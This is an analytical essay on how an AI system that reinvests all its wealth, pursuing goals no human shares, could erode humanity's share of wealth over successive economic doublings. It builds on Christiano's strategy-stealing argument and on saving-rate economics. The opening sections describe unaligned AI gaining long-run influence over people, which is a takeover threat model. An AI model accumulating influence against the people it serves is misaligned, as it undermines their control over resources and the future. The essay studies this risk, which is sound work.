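# How many economic doublings remain before physical limits, and what they do to humanity's share of wealth

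## The question and the quantities it needs

If artificial intelligence comes to do most of the work in an economy, income will go mainly to the owners of its machines, land and energy. How rich each owner becomes will then depend on the return they earn and how much of it they reinvest. Some researchers also expect AI to make the economy grow many times faster than it does today, and some expect AI systems to hold wealth and use it for goals that no human shares. An AI system that cares only about the distant future has little reason to consume anything, whereas people consume much of what they earn. The question is how much this difference would reduce the human share, meaning the fraction of all wealth that humans, or AI systems acting for them, control, before growth runs out of energy and matter.

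In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considered a world in which humans hold 99% of all wealth, an AI system with other goals holds the remaining 1%, and both can invest equally well. He asked whether humans could then expect about 99% of the universe's resources to end up serving human purposes. He began from an argument by Jessica Taylor in which the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI. If every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry all 100 parties should expect the same result, so the humans together should expect to end up with 99%.

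The conclusion depends on that "if", which Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is "flexible" in his sense if the humans can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. The assumption is most plausible for money, because an AI that works for humans can buy and build whatever the unaligned AI buys and builds, and the humans receive the proceeds.

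Taylor's argument also requires a prize of fixed size, and Christiano gives a physical reason to think it is nearly fixed. What anyone can achieve in the very long run depends mostly on distant stars. Decisions made today might shift the date of space colonisation by decades, but astronomical change takes billions of years, so the total hardly varies. The argument is therefore about shares, since what one party gains, another loses. Christiano acknowledges gaps in this reasoning. For example, a minority willing to destroy the world unless it gets half has a strategy that the majority cannot copy.

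That threat is one of eleven ways he lists that strategy-stealing can fail. The first is that people learn to build smart AI systems but not aligned ones, and so have nothing to copy the strategy with. The eleventh concerns spending, because people care about many things besides their influence over the distant future. If the AI devotes all its resources to that influence and humans devote only a tenth of theirs, Christiano writes, the AI might well end up with 10% of the influence rather than 1%. (These figures are rounded. If the AI has 1 unit and humans have 99, the humans' units count as only 9.9, so the AI's share is 1/10.9, or 9.2%.) He calls this a "one-time advantage" that leaves the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing unchanged, and adds that a majority might recover it, for example by taxing savers. A party that cares only about the future might also expand more ruthlessly, or defend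 itself in ways that reduce present welfare. He guesses that these complications are small but is not confident.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, objected in the comments under Christiano's post that the treatment was "too glib". He argued that people might conclude, after enough reflection, that they should have put far more weight on the long term. Setting aside only a tenth would then be a mistake, and even a one-time advantage for the AI could make them "lose much of the potential value of the universe". He was also unsure whether the advantage was one-time. Christiano replied to the worry about people neglecting the future, and said he was particularly concerned that they might hand resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He did not address Dai's doubt that the advantage was one-time.

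Dai's first point looks stronger when the AI starts with a larger share of wealth. If it starts with 1%, humans' one-time loss is about eight percentage points. If it starts with half and humans still devote only a tenth of their wealth to the future, the AI has 50 units devoted to the future against humans' 5, and it ends up with 91%. Humans' share falls from 50% to 9%, so even a one-time loss can take most of what they have. His second point matters even when the AI starts with a small share.

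### Paid once, or at every doubling

"Spending a tenth" on the future can mean two things. In the first, people would put 9.9 of their 99 units into a fund that reinvests everything, and consume the other 89.1 over time. The fund would grow exactly as fast as the AI's holding, so the AI's share would stay at 9.2% of the two combined. After ten doublings, for example, the AI's 1 unit would have grown to 1,024 and the fund to about 10,140.

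Now suppose that people keep all 99 units invested and consume nine tenths of the income each year. Their wealth grows at a tenth of the AI's rate. By the time the AI's unit has doubled ten times, theirs has doubled once, to 198, and the AI owns 84% of all wealth. After ten more AI doublings, humans own about 0.04%. These people own more than the ones who set up the fund until some point between the AI's third and fourth doubling, and less from then on.

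Christiano's simplification fits the fund. He proposes considering only people's preferences about the long term and treating someone who cares less about it as a smaller investor. This is reasonable if people keep separate money for the long term and never borrow from it for other purposes. A household that spends most of its income and saves the rest has not divided its money this way.

Christiano's earlier *Why might the future be good?* (2013) describes a continuing process in which natural selection favors patience once creatures can plan ahead and pass on their values. Among investors with different time preferences, the more patient eventually accumulate much of the wealth, and he expected something similar in politics and family size. He saw this as good news because concern for one's own near future would die out, leaving people's long-term wants, which he thought were mostly altruistic.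 But he also argued that selection among far-sighted planners does not favor some values over others. An AI system with alien goals therefore benefits from patience as much as an altruist does, and will gain ground on an altruist who reinvests less.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a more recent essay by the economist Philip Trammell, works out when such differences accumulate. It starts from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell thinks this was probably wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. A third hammer, for example, adds little for someone with two hands. When the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, which offset the concentration of wealth. Once machines can replace labour, this no longer happens. If everyone then faced the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned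 the same return and suffered no shocks to their wealth, inequality would settle at a high but stable level. But if some people persistently save more than others, their incomes pull "ever further away" from everyone else's.

The owners in that essay are human families and foundations, but the arithmetic is the same when the patient owner is an AI system. This is a good reason to treat the repeated loss as the default and the one-time loss as a special case that people would have to arrange, through a fund or something similar. The weak point is the word "persistently", because nobody knows whether people would keep consuming the same fraction of their income as it grew a thousandfold.

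### Doublings, shares and growth rates

A doubling is growth by a factor of two, however long it takes. The number of doublings in an expansion is the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor. A thousandfold expansion takes about ten doublings, a millionfold expansion about twenty, and a billionfold expansion about thirty. A tenfold error in estimating the physical limits therefore changes the estimated number of remaining doublings by only about 3.3.

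The number of remaining doublings is finite because growth must stop at saturation, the point at which all accessible energy and matter are in use. Judging by what natural resources earn, today's economy is far from saturation. Trammell's essay puts their share of world income at around 5% and supposes that it would rise to 100% as an advanced economy filled the world with solar panels and robot factories, though it might stay low for a long time first.

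The number of doublings also depends on whether we count the AI's wealth or the whole economy. Suppose humans start with 99 units of wealth and consume all their income, while an AI starts with 1 unit and reinvests everything. After seven doublings the AI has 128 units, but total wealth has grown only from 100 to 227, or about 1.2 doublings. The two counts differ because the AI starts small, and they rise together once it owns nearly everything. An owner that goes from 1% of all wealth to almost all of it doubles its wealth about 6.6 more times than the economy doubles. Physical limits apply to the economy as a whole, so a count of doublings based on energy or total output understates how often the patient owner's wealth can double.

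The human share is human wealth divided by all wealth, while the ratio is human wealth divided by the AI's. In the same example, the human share starts at 99%, a ratio of 99 to 1, and the ratio halves every time the AI's wealth doubles. The share falls less evenly, to 92.5% after three doublings and then to 43.6% after four more, so people watching only their share would see little change at first. Because the ratio falls by the same factor at each step, the algebra of share erosion, the fall in the human share that comes from a difference in consumption, is simpler in ratios.

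The growth rate determines how long each doubling takes. If wealth grows continuously at a rate r, its doubling time is 0.693/r, or about 23 years at 3% a year and about one year at 70%. Most published figures instead give the increase from one year to the next. The two measures nearly agree for slow growth but differ more for fast growth. Wealth that increases by 70% each year takes 1.3 years to double, and wealth that doubles every year has a yearly increase of 100% and a continuous rate of 69.3%.

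| Yearly increase | Continuous rate | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.07% | 2.05% | 33.8 years | 338 years |
| 3% | 2.96% | 23.4 years | 234 years |
| 18% | 16.6% | 4.2 years | 42 years |
| 30% | 26.2% | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| 100% | 69.3% | 1 year | 10 years |
| 300% | 138.6% | 6 months | 5 years |

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as growth of world output by more than 30% a year, and later writers have kept that threshold. It is roughly ten times today's rate, which he puts at about 3%. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a historical trend of 2.07% for the world economy, which makes the doubling time ten years longer. In one of that paper's scenarios, growth rises steadily to 18% a year by 2045. Another scenario follows Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former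 OpenAI researcher, and has growth reach 15% in 2027 and 30% from 2028 onwards. Aschenbrenner himself thought "multiple doublings a year" quite possible, and the last line of the table shows two doublings a year.

Economists disagree widely about whether AI will cause explosive growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) compares the 30% view with that of Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, expects growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, in which case the human share never becomes an issue. Saving rates matter only if people and their property rights survive.

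In such a world, ten doublings of the AI's wealth might take 234 years or ten. The people who consumed nine tenths of their income end up with 16% of all wealth either way, because their share depends on the fraction they consume and the number of doublings, not on how long the doublings take. This assumes that they consume the same fraction whether their income grows by 0.3% a year or 7%.

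## When the loss of share depends on doublings and not on years

Suppose humans and an AI system earn the same yearly return r on what they own. Humans reinvest a fraction s_H of that income, the AI reinvests a fraction s_A, and both consume the rest. Human wealth then grows at the rate s_H × r and the AI's wealth at s_A × r. For example, an owner with 100 units who earns 5% and reinvests half adds 2.5 units in a year, so their wealth grows by 2.5%, half the return.

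Over t years of continuous growth, the two fortunes grow by these factors:

human wealth: e^(s_H × r × t)

AI wealth: e^(s_A × r × t)

The return and the time enter both exponents in the same way, so the human exponent is always s_H/s_A times the AI's. If the AI's wealth has doubled N times, it has grown by a factor of 2^N, and human wealth must have grown by 2^(N × s_H/s_A). Dividing the second factor by the first gives the change in the ratio of human to AI wealth:

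ratio after N doublings = starting ratio × 2^(−dN), where d = 1 − s_H/s_A

The number d is the loss per doubling. Neither r nor t appears in the formula. They determine only when the AI's wealth completes its Nth doubling (N = s_A × r × t / 0.693), so a return twice as high halves the wait. The return doesn't have to be constant. If it stays at 3% for decades and then jumps to 80%, both owners' growth rates rise in the same proportion, and the human exponent is still s_H/s_A times the AI's.

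When the AI reinvests everything, d is the fraction of income that humans consume. At d = 0.5, the ratio falls by 29% with each doubling of the AI's wealth and halves every two doublings. At d = 1, when humans consume all their income, it halves with each doubling. If humans also sell assets to pay for consumption, s_H is negative and d exceeds 1. If the AI also consumes part of its income, d is larger than the difference between the fractions of income that humans and the AI consume. With s_A = 0.8 and s_H = 0.4, that difference is 0.4 but d is 0.5, because the AI takes longer to double its wealth and the ratio falls throughout that longer period.

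The derivation assumes that both owners earn the same return, both consume a constant fraction of their income, neither gives wealth to the other or takes it, and neither earns wages.

### The same loss in two years or fifty-three

Damon Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives an example with two countries in place of humans and AI. They start at equal size, and each could grow at 0.80 a year if it reinvested everything. One does, and the other reinvests half. After two years, Binder writes, the first produces twice as much as the second.

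The exponents are 0.80 × 2 = 1.6 for the first country and 0.8 for the second. The first has grown by a factor of 4.95 and the second by 2.23, so the first is now 2.2 times as large as the second. The loss-per-doubling formula gives the same answer. The first country has doubled 2.3 times and d is 0.5, so the ratio of the second to the first has fallen to 2^(−1.15), or 0.45. The country that saves half has gone from 50% of their combined production to 31%.

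At a return of 3% a year, the first country's exponent reaches 1.6 after 53 years. By then the two countries have again grown by factors of 4.95 and 2.23, and the second again has 31%. Binder uses the example to argue that competition would push countries, firms and individuals to consume less, since an aggressive investor could overtake the others "in a few years". It would take so little time only because the return is high. At ordinary growth rates, the same saving rates would produce the same shift in shares over half a century, provided that capital produced everything without workers.

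A tax example in *Capital in the 22nd Century* has the same structure. An investor holds equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax rate, and the investor sends all new investment to the other. The essay estimates that the low-tax country will hold twice as much capital as the other after around a decade if the interest rate is 5%, and within a year if it is 100%. If the investor reinvests the income from both countries, this happens when the total has grown by half, whatever the interest rate. That growth takes about eight years at 5% and about five months at 100%.

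### The AI's doublings and the economy's

N is the number of times the AI's wealth doubles, whereas physical limits cap the number of times the whole economy can double. Using the economy's number as N in the formula makes the answer wrong, sometimes by a lot.

If humans start with 99% of all wealth and consume half their income, while the AI reinvests everything, then d = 0.5. After ten doublings of the AI's wealth, the ratio of human to AI wealth has fallen from 99 to 99 × 2^(−5), or about 3.1, which leaves humans with 76% of the total. Human wealth is then 32 times its starting level and the AI's is 1,024 times. Because the AI started with only 1%, total wealth is 42 times its starting level, which is 5.4 doublings.

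To find the human share after ten doublings of the economy, call the AI's growth factor x. Human wealth has then grown by x^0.5, and total wealth, which started at 1, must have reached 2^10:

0.99 x^0.5 + 0.01 x = 1024

This is a quadratic equation in the square root of x. Its positive solution is x^0.5 = 274.3, so x is about 75,200 and the AI's wealth has doubled 16.2 times. Humans own 0.99 × 274.3, or about 272 of the 1,024 units, which is a 27% share.

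So "ten doublings" can mean a human share of 76% or of 27%. For other saving rates, the exponent 0.5 becomes 1 − d, and the equation has to be solved numerically. The table gives the results for several values of d, always with humans starting at 99% and the AI reinvesting everything.

| Fraction of income humans consume (d) | Human share after ten doublings of the AI's wealth | Human share after ten doublings of the economy | Doublings of the AI's wealth until the two are equal | Doublings of the economy until the two are equal |
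|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 98% | 66.3 | 60.6 |
| 0.25 | 95% | 91% | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 27% | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| 0.75 | 35% | 1.7% | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 16% | 0.3% | 7.4 | 1.7 |

Whether we count doublings of the economy or of the AI's wealth hardly matters if people consume a tenth of their income. They still own nearly everything after the economy has doubled ten times, so it has grown almost as fast as the AI's wealth. The choice matters a great deal once people consume half their income or more. If they consume nine tenths (d = 0.9), human wealth barely grows and most of the economy's growth has to come from the AI's wealth, which must become about a hundred thousand times larger for the economy to double ten times.

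The last two columns give the crossover, the point at which humans and the AI own equal amounts. The ratio of human to AI wealth starts at 99 and must fall to 1, so the crossover comes when dN = log2(99), or about 6.6. The AI's wealth therefore doubles about 6.6/d times before the crossover. The economy doubles about 5.6 fewer times than that, whatever d is.

The starting share affects the timing of the crossover less than the fraction of income humans consume. If humans begin with 99.9% and the AI with 0.1%, a tenth of its earlier share, dN has to reach 10 instead of 6.6. At d = 0.5, the economy doubles about 11 times before the crossover instead of 7.6. The AI's smaller starting share delays the crossover by 3.4 doublings of the economy, whereas consuming a quarter of income instead of half delays it by 13.

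A count based on output can also be too high. Income is wealth times the return on it. If better technology raised the return on the same machines from 3% to 80%, income would rise 27-fold, or almost five doublings, without changing anyone's share. Shares erode only through growth that owners finance by reinvesting. A forecast that counts doublings of output from today should therefore subtract those that come from a higher return before using the equation.

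### When the premises fail

Some departures from the four premises change the size of d, and others bring the calendar back in.

When humans and AIs earn different returns, the loss of share still depends only on doublings if the ratio between the returns is fixed. If humans reinvest half their income but earn only three quarters of the AI's return, their wealth grows at three eighths of the AI's rate and d rises from 0.5 to 0.625, however fast the economy grows. If the gap is instead a fixed number of percentage points, d depends on the growth rate. Suppose both owners reinvest everything but humans lose one percentage point of return to fees. When the AI earns 3%, humans earn two thirds as much and d is 0.33. When the AI earns 80%, d is only about 0.01. Humans therefore lose much more of their share per doubling when growth is slow.

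Equal returns are a strong assumption. *Capital in the 22nd Century* predicts that large investors will go on earning more than small ones, because some investments carry fixed costs and some of the fastest-growing firms are closed to the public. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. The essay also predicts that AI advisers will make investing skill roughly equal among people who spend the same amount on advice, but investors would still differ in their appetite for risk. Among investors who save equally and choose from the same opportunities, those who come close to following the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth in the long run. An AI system that follows the rule would grow its wealth faster than cautious humans, even if those humans consumed nothing.

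The no-transfer premise excludes taxes, gifts and theft, but it allows trade. When people buy food from a factory that the AI owns, the price covers the cost of production and the ordinary return on the factory, which r already includes. Governments could use transfers to stop the erosion. They could also leave wealth where it is and change the saving rates. The essay suggests a minimum spending rate for everyone, similar to the one that American foundations face. If the law made every owner consume at least half of their income, s_A would be 0.5, and humans who consumed half would lose no share. Growth would be slower for everybody, and the rule would only work on owners whom the law can reach.

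A constant wage can delay the crossover but can't prevent it, because the loss per doubling stays the same. If people consume the same fraction of a constant wage w as of their other income, and the return r is also constant, the wage is equivalent to extra starting wealth of w/r. A wage of 5 units a year is then equivalent to 100 units of capital at a return of 5%, but to only 5 units at a return of 100%. Preventing the crossover would take wages that grow along with the economy, as they did while production with machines required workers.

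The premise about consumption is the hardest to judge. In the example with d = 0.5, human wealth is 274 times its starting level after ten doublings of the economy, and people may well consume a different fraction of their income by then. If that fraction changes only with their wealth, the result still depends on doublings and can be calculated by adding up d over them. Five doublings at 0.5 and five at 0.2 have the same effect as ten at 0.35. The result depends on calendar time if people instead spend a fixed amount or a fixed percentage of their assets each year.

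*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) gives some reason to expect people to save more as AI approaches. In its model, households expect their relative wealth to determine how much AI labour they will control, so each saves more to enlarge its share. Because they all do this, their relative gains cancel, and they give up consumption without enlarging their shares. But an AI that already reinvests all its income can't save more in response, so extra saving by humans would reduce d and preserve some of their joint share, even if no household gained relative to the others.

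The derivation also treats humans as a single owner with a single saving rate, and this may matter more than any of the four premises. Suppose that people who hold a tenth of human wealth reinvest everything, as the AI does, and the rest reinvest half. The savers' 9.9 units then grow as fast as the AI's single unit, as the fund did in the earlier example. After ten doublings of the AI's wealth, humans own 93% of the total rather than 76%, and their share can never fall below 91%. The savers would by then own 78% of all human wealth, and their part would keep rising. A small group of determined savers can therefore protect the human share while most people's part of it shrinks. This is good news for someone who worries about AI systems with alien goals but not for someone who worries about inequality, and it requires the savers to keep reinvesting everything through every doubling.

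### Why the most patient owner might end up with everything

Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if households discount the future at different constant rates, the most patient ones will eventually own all the capital. *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016) describes this end state, in which everyone else has no capital and lives off wages. Becker (1980) derived the outcome formally in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*.

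In *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998), a household adds to its capital only if the return, after depreciation, exceeds its time preference, the yearly rate at which it discounts later well-being merely because it comes later. If one household has a time preference of 3%, another has 5%, and capital returns 6%, both save at first. As machines accumulate faster than workers, the return falls. Once it drops below 5%, the less patient household starts to consume its capital while the other keeps saving. The economy settles when the return reaches 3%, and by then the less patient household has only its wages left.

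This resembles share erosion but rests on different assumptions. Ramsey's households live forever, or care about their heirs as much as about themselves, and their time preferences never change. They choose how much to save, whereas the doubling formula takes saving rates as given. Most importantly, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, because production still needs workers. The falling return leads the less patient household to sell its capital instead of saving slowly. If machines could replace workers and capital kept returning 80%, both households would keep getting richer, although the less patient one's share of wealth would shrink.

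Ramsey's conjecture also describes only the final distribution of wealth, not how much anyone loses along the way. The doubling formula gives the loss at every step, and it implies that humans keep some share after any finite number of doublings, so it is more useful while the economy is growing. Ramsey's reasoning could become relevant again after saturation. If the return then fell below people's time preference but stayed above the AI's, people would have a reason to sell their land and machines to the AI, and the human share would keep falling even without further growth.

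Economists have found several ways to avoid the one-owner outcome. In *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences*, everyone keeps some capital because the weight people give to the future varies with their circumstances and each owner takes the others' decisions into account. People might also become less patient as they grow richer, which would narrow the gaps between their fortunes. Andolfatto and Redekop find this unrealistic because they see no tendency for wealthy people to accumulate less as their wealth grows. That is their impression, not a measurement, but if it is right, the human saving rate at least shouldn't fall as people get richer.

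Their own solution is a model in which a fixed fraction of people die each period and leave their fortunes to heirs whose patience is drawn at random. A patient person accumulates wealth for a lifetime, then leaves it to someone who is on average less patient and may spend it. This keeps wealth spread across many households, and it may be part of the answer to a puzzle Christiano raised in *Machine intelligence and capital*. He predicted that the most patient investors would come to own most of the wealth, but the world economy shows no sign of being controlled by long-term interests or of having saving rates close to 1.

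If mortality has held the process back, the past is a poor guide to an economy that includes AI owners. An AI system with stable goals has no heirs who might squander its fortune, so random inheritance would interrupt saving only among humans.

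## Spending habits that make calendar time matter

Someone who always consumes half of their income spends twice as much whenever their income doubles, even if it doubles every month. Few people budget like this. An endowment may pay out a percentage of its assets each year, a retired couple may live on a fixed sum, and a family offered a very high return may put off spending to earn it. Under these three habits, the share of wealth humans lose depends partly on how many years growth takes, and they lose less when growth is fast. In most of the examples below, as before, humans and the AI earn the same return and the AI reinvests everything.

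### A percentage of wealth, or a fixed sum

Suppose humans consume a fraction c of their wealth each year. Their wealth then grows at r − c and the AI's at r, so after T years:

ratio of human to AI wealth = starting ratio × e^(−cT)

The return doesn't affect how much humans lose in a year, only how many years the doublings take. Spending a fraction c of wealth at a return r is the same as spending c/r of income, so the loss per doubling, d, is c/r, which is small when the return is high.

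Suppose humans spend c = 3% of their wealth each year while the AI's wealth doubles ten times. At a 3% return, the ten doublings take 231 years, humans spend all their income, and the ratio of human to AI wealth falls to 1/1,024 of its starting value. If the AI's wealth doubles every year, the ratio falls to 74% of its starting value, and if it doubles every month, the ratio falls to 97.5%. Humans who start with 99% of all wealth end with 8.8%, 98.7% and 99.0% respectively.

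Some institutions already spend this way. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. If the AI's wealth doubled every year, a foundation spending at that rate would still have 61% of its starting ratio to the AI's wealth after ten doublings. *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2021) mentions a similar rule in Norway, where the government may spend 3% of its sovereign wealth fund each year.

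However, the Norwegian figure is an estimate of the fund's normal return, and it used to be 4%. If the fund began to earn 80% a year and officials updated their estimate, the same rule would let the government spend all of the fund's income, and d would be 1. Limiting spending to a percentage of wealth protects the spender only if people don't raise the percentage when returns rise.

A fixed sum protects the spender more. If an owner starts with wealth W0 and spends an amount C every year, then after t years:

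wealth = (W0 − C/r) × e^(rt) + C/r

C/r is the amount of capital whose income pays for the spending forever. The rest of the owner's capital grows as fast as the AI's wealth, so the owner suffers only Christiano's one-time loss.

An owner with 100 units of wealth might spend 2 a year. At a return of 3%, funding that spending indefinitely takes 66.7 units, so the owner eventually keeps a third of the starting ratio. At 5%, they keep 60%. If wealth doubles every year, the spending takes only 2.9 units and they keep 97%. At 1%, the spending would take 200 units, so the owner runs out of money after 69 years.

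Spending doesn't have to stay fixed for the loss to happen only once. If it grows at a rate g that is lower than r, it ties up C/(r − g) at the start. Suppose the owner's spending starts at 2 units and grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year, which makes it more than seven times as high after a decade. If wealth could double every year without spending, this owner still keeps 96% of the starting ratio, because their spending grows more slowly than their wealth could.

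### Saving that responds to the return

Economists usually derive saving from people's preferences instead of assuming a habit. The standard model, which goes back to Ramsey, uses two numbers, time preference (rho) and the elasticity of marginal utility (eta). When someone's consumption rises by 1%, the value they get from one more unit falls by about eta percent. Doubling their consumption therefore cuts that value to a half if eta is 1 and to a quarter if eta is 2.

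Imagine someone deciding whether to postpone a little consumption for a year. They gain the return r. Against that, they dislike waiting, which costs them rho. And if their consumption is growing at a rate g, they will be richer when the money arrives and will value it less, which costs them eta × g. It pays to save more until the gain equals the two costs, r = rho + eta × g. Rearranging this gives the growth of their consumption:

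g = (r − rho)/eta

If the return r is constant and the owner has no wages, their wealth grows at the same rate as their consumption, and they consume the rest of the return each year. Johns Hopkins University's *Consumption Under Perfect Foresight and CRRA Utility* derives from the full lifetime problem that yearly consumption is approximately (r − (r − rho)/eta) times wealth. At r = 5%, rho = 1% and eta = 2, wealth grows by 2% a year and the owner consumes 3% of it, or three fifths of their income.

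When eta = 1, the return cancels out and the owner consumes rho times their wealth each year. A higher return makes them richer, which is a reason to spend more, but it also raises the reward for waiting, which is an equally strong reason to spend less. So someone with a time preference of 1% spends 1% of their wealth a year, whether the return is 3% or 80%. The percentage-of-wealth rule is therefore the best plan for anyone whose eta is 1.

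Suppose the AI also follows the Ramsey rule and differs from humans only in time preference. Both have eta = 2, but rho is 3% for humans and 1% for the AI. At a return of 5%, human wealth grows at 1% a year and the AI's at 2%. At a return of 80%, the rates are 38.5% and 39.5%. The gap is one percentage point in both cases, so the ratio of human to AI wealth falls by about 1% a year in both. Ten doublings of the AI's wealth take 347 years in the slow economy, and the ratio falls to 3% of its starting value. In the fast economy they take under 18 years, and the ratio falls only to 84%.

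The effect of a difference in eta depends instead on the number of doublings. Suppose humans and the AI both have a time preference of 1%, but eta is 2 for humans and 1 for the AI. At a return of 5%, human wealth grows at 2% and the AI's at 4%. At a return of 80%, the rates are 39.5% and 79%. Human wealth grows half as fast at any return, so d is 0.5. After ten doublings of the AI's wealth, the ratio of human to AI wealth is 3% of its starting value, however quickly the doublings happen.

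People who follow the Ramsey rule alongside an AI that reinvests everything usually lose in both ways. After N doublings of the AI's wealth, which take T years at a constant return, they keep this fraction of the starting ratio:

2^(−N(1 − 1/eta)) × e^(−rho × T/eta)

Only the second factor shrinks with time, so faster growth brings it close to 1 but leaves the first unchanged. At eta = 1.35, people facing very high returns reinvest 1/1.35, or 74%, of their income, so d is about 0.26. Over ten doublings of the AI's wealth, they keep at most 17% of the starting ratio, even if growth is instantaneous.

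If eta is below 1, the rule stops working at high returns. The Johns Hopkins derivation requires consumption to grow at a rate below the return, and with eta = 0.8 and rho = 1% that condition fails once the return exceeds 5%. Above 5%, no plan is best because postponing consumption always looks better, so a person with these preferences would behave like the patient AI.

### Estimates of eta

Much therefore depends on whether eta is close to 1 or well above it. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed academics who had published on how governments should discount the future costs and benefits of public projects. They asked what values an international organisation should use for horizons of more than a century. Among the 173 who gave a value for eta, the most common answer and the median were both 1, the mean was 1.35, and answers ranged from 0 to 5. For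 time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% a year, and the mean was 1.1%.

These are recommendations for public policy. Someone may think a government should have no time preference and still spend their own salary every month. The respondents were also thinking about ordinary growth, since none forecast growth in consumption per person of more than 5% a year. Groom and Maddison used several approaches to estimate eta for the United Kingdom and got 1.5, with a confidence interval that excludes 1.

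Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, inferred eta from how people's working hours respond to wages. People don't work much less when their wages rise, which implies that extra consumption doesn't quickly lose its value. If it did, they would cut their hours much more, since they could afford what they wanted with less work. From 33 sets of published estimates, Chetty calculated a mean eta of 0.71 and a range from 0.15 to 1.78. The mean rises to 0.97 if he allows for people getting more out of consumption when they work more. An eta above 2 would require people to cut their hours more sharply than any of the studies found.

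Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates of relative risk aversion from 92 studies. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish large results, they found a mean of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder cites their review, Chetty's work and the expert survey for a range of about 1 to 2.

Much of this evidence measures risk aversion, but when the return is certain, the Ramsey rule needs only people's unwillingness to shift consumption from one date to another. The standard model uses eta for both, though they can differ. Someone might refuse every gamble yet happily live frugally for ten years to have a richer old age. Elminejad and colleagues used studies that separate the two to estimate risk aversion. Chetty also points out that his bound doesn't restrict the unwillingness to shift consumption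 over time. In *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), an earlier version of the review, Elminejad and colleagues caution that their mean of 1 doesn't justify setting eta to 1 throughout the model.

Their reason is an earlier review of the quantity that the Ramsey rule does need. *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek 2015) examined 2,735 estimates from 169 studies of how strongly consumption growth responds to the return, which in the standard model is 1/eta. After a correction for selective reporting, the mean for people who own assets was around 0.3 to 0.4. That implies an eta between 2.5 and 3.3. At high returns, these owners would reinvest only 30% to 40% of their income, so d would be 0.6 to 0.7. Estimates from national totals averaged zero after the correction. Taken literally, this would mean that people never postpone consumption to earn a higher return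 and consume all their income. Havranek concludes that values of 1/eta above 0.8, or an eta below 1.25, don't fit most of the evidence.

Two points make this less bleak for the human share. Havranek, Irsova and Rusnak found that rich households and asset holders, who own most of the wealth, respond more strongly to returns than other people do. Economists also disagree about what these studies measure, because most of the studies assume that a single parameter governs both risk and timing. Some argue that the resulting number describes risk aversion better than saving. Still, an eta of 1.35 looks optimistic as a description of how people behave, and an eta of 1 looks even more so.

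The table compares the spending rules over ten doublings of the AI's wealth. The Ramsey rows use a time preference of 1.1%, the mean in the expert survey.

| Human spending rule | Starting ratio kept at a 3% return | Kept if the AI's wealth doubles yearly | Kept if it doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of income | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 3% of wealth a year | 0.1% | 74% | 97.5% |
| 2 units a year from an initial 100 | 33% | 97% | 99.8% |
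| Ramsey rule, eta = 1 | 8% | 90% | 99% |
| Ramsey rule, eta = 1.35 | 2.5% | 15% | 16% |
| Ramsey rule, eta = 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

If humans start with 99% of all wealth and the ratio of human to non-human wealth falls to 15% of its initial value, they still own 94% at the end. If the ratio falls to 0.9% of that value, they own slightly less than half.

Binder's own example falls between the last two rows. He calculates that an automated economy able to grow at 0.59 a year would grow at 0.32 under Ramsey saving, so its owners would reinvest 54% of what they could. His figures fit an eta of 1.5 and a time preference of 10% a year. That time preference is very high, but he argues that the danger of catastrophe or political upheaval during an AI-driven boom could make people discount the future heavily. If the AI's wealth doubled every year for ten years, a 10% time preference would cut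 the ratio roughly in half, and an eta of 1.5 would divide it by another ten. So when growth is this fast, even unusually impatient people would lose more through eta than through impatience.

### How households save today

The Norwegian study by Fagereng and colleagues gives an unusually complete picture of saving by rich and poor. Norway taxes wealth, so its tax authorities collect the value of each household's assets every year, mostly from banks, employers and brokers rather than from households. The researchers used records from 2005 to 2015 to calculate saving in two ways. Net saving is income minus consumption, excluding changes in asset prices. Gross saving is the total change in a household's wealth, including price changes.

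Among households with positive wealth, the median net saving rate was about 7% of income at nearly every level of wealth. It also stayed flat when the researchers compared households of similar age, income and past saving. The gross rate, which counts capital gains as saving, rose steeply with wealth and reached about 50% for the richest 1%. It rose because rich households owned houses and shares that went up in price and kept them, which the researchers call "saving by holding".

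This is hard to reconcile with spending a fixed sum. If people stopped raising their consumption once they had enough, the net saving rate would climb towards 100% among the very rich. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004) did find that American households with higher lifetime incomes save a larger fraction of their income. But researchers have to estimate lifetime income, whereas the Norwegian records contain wealth directly. And the saving rate can rise with income even if spending keeps rising too.

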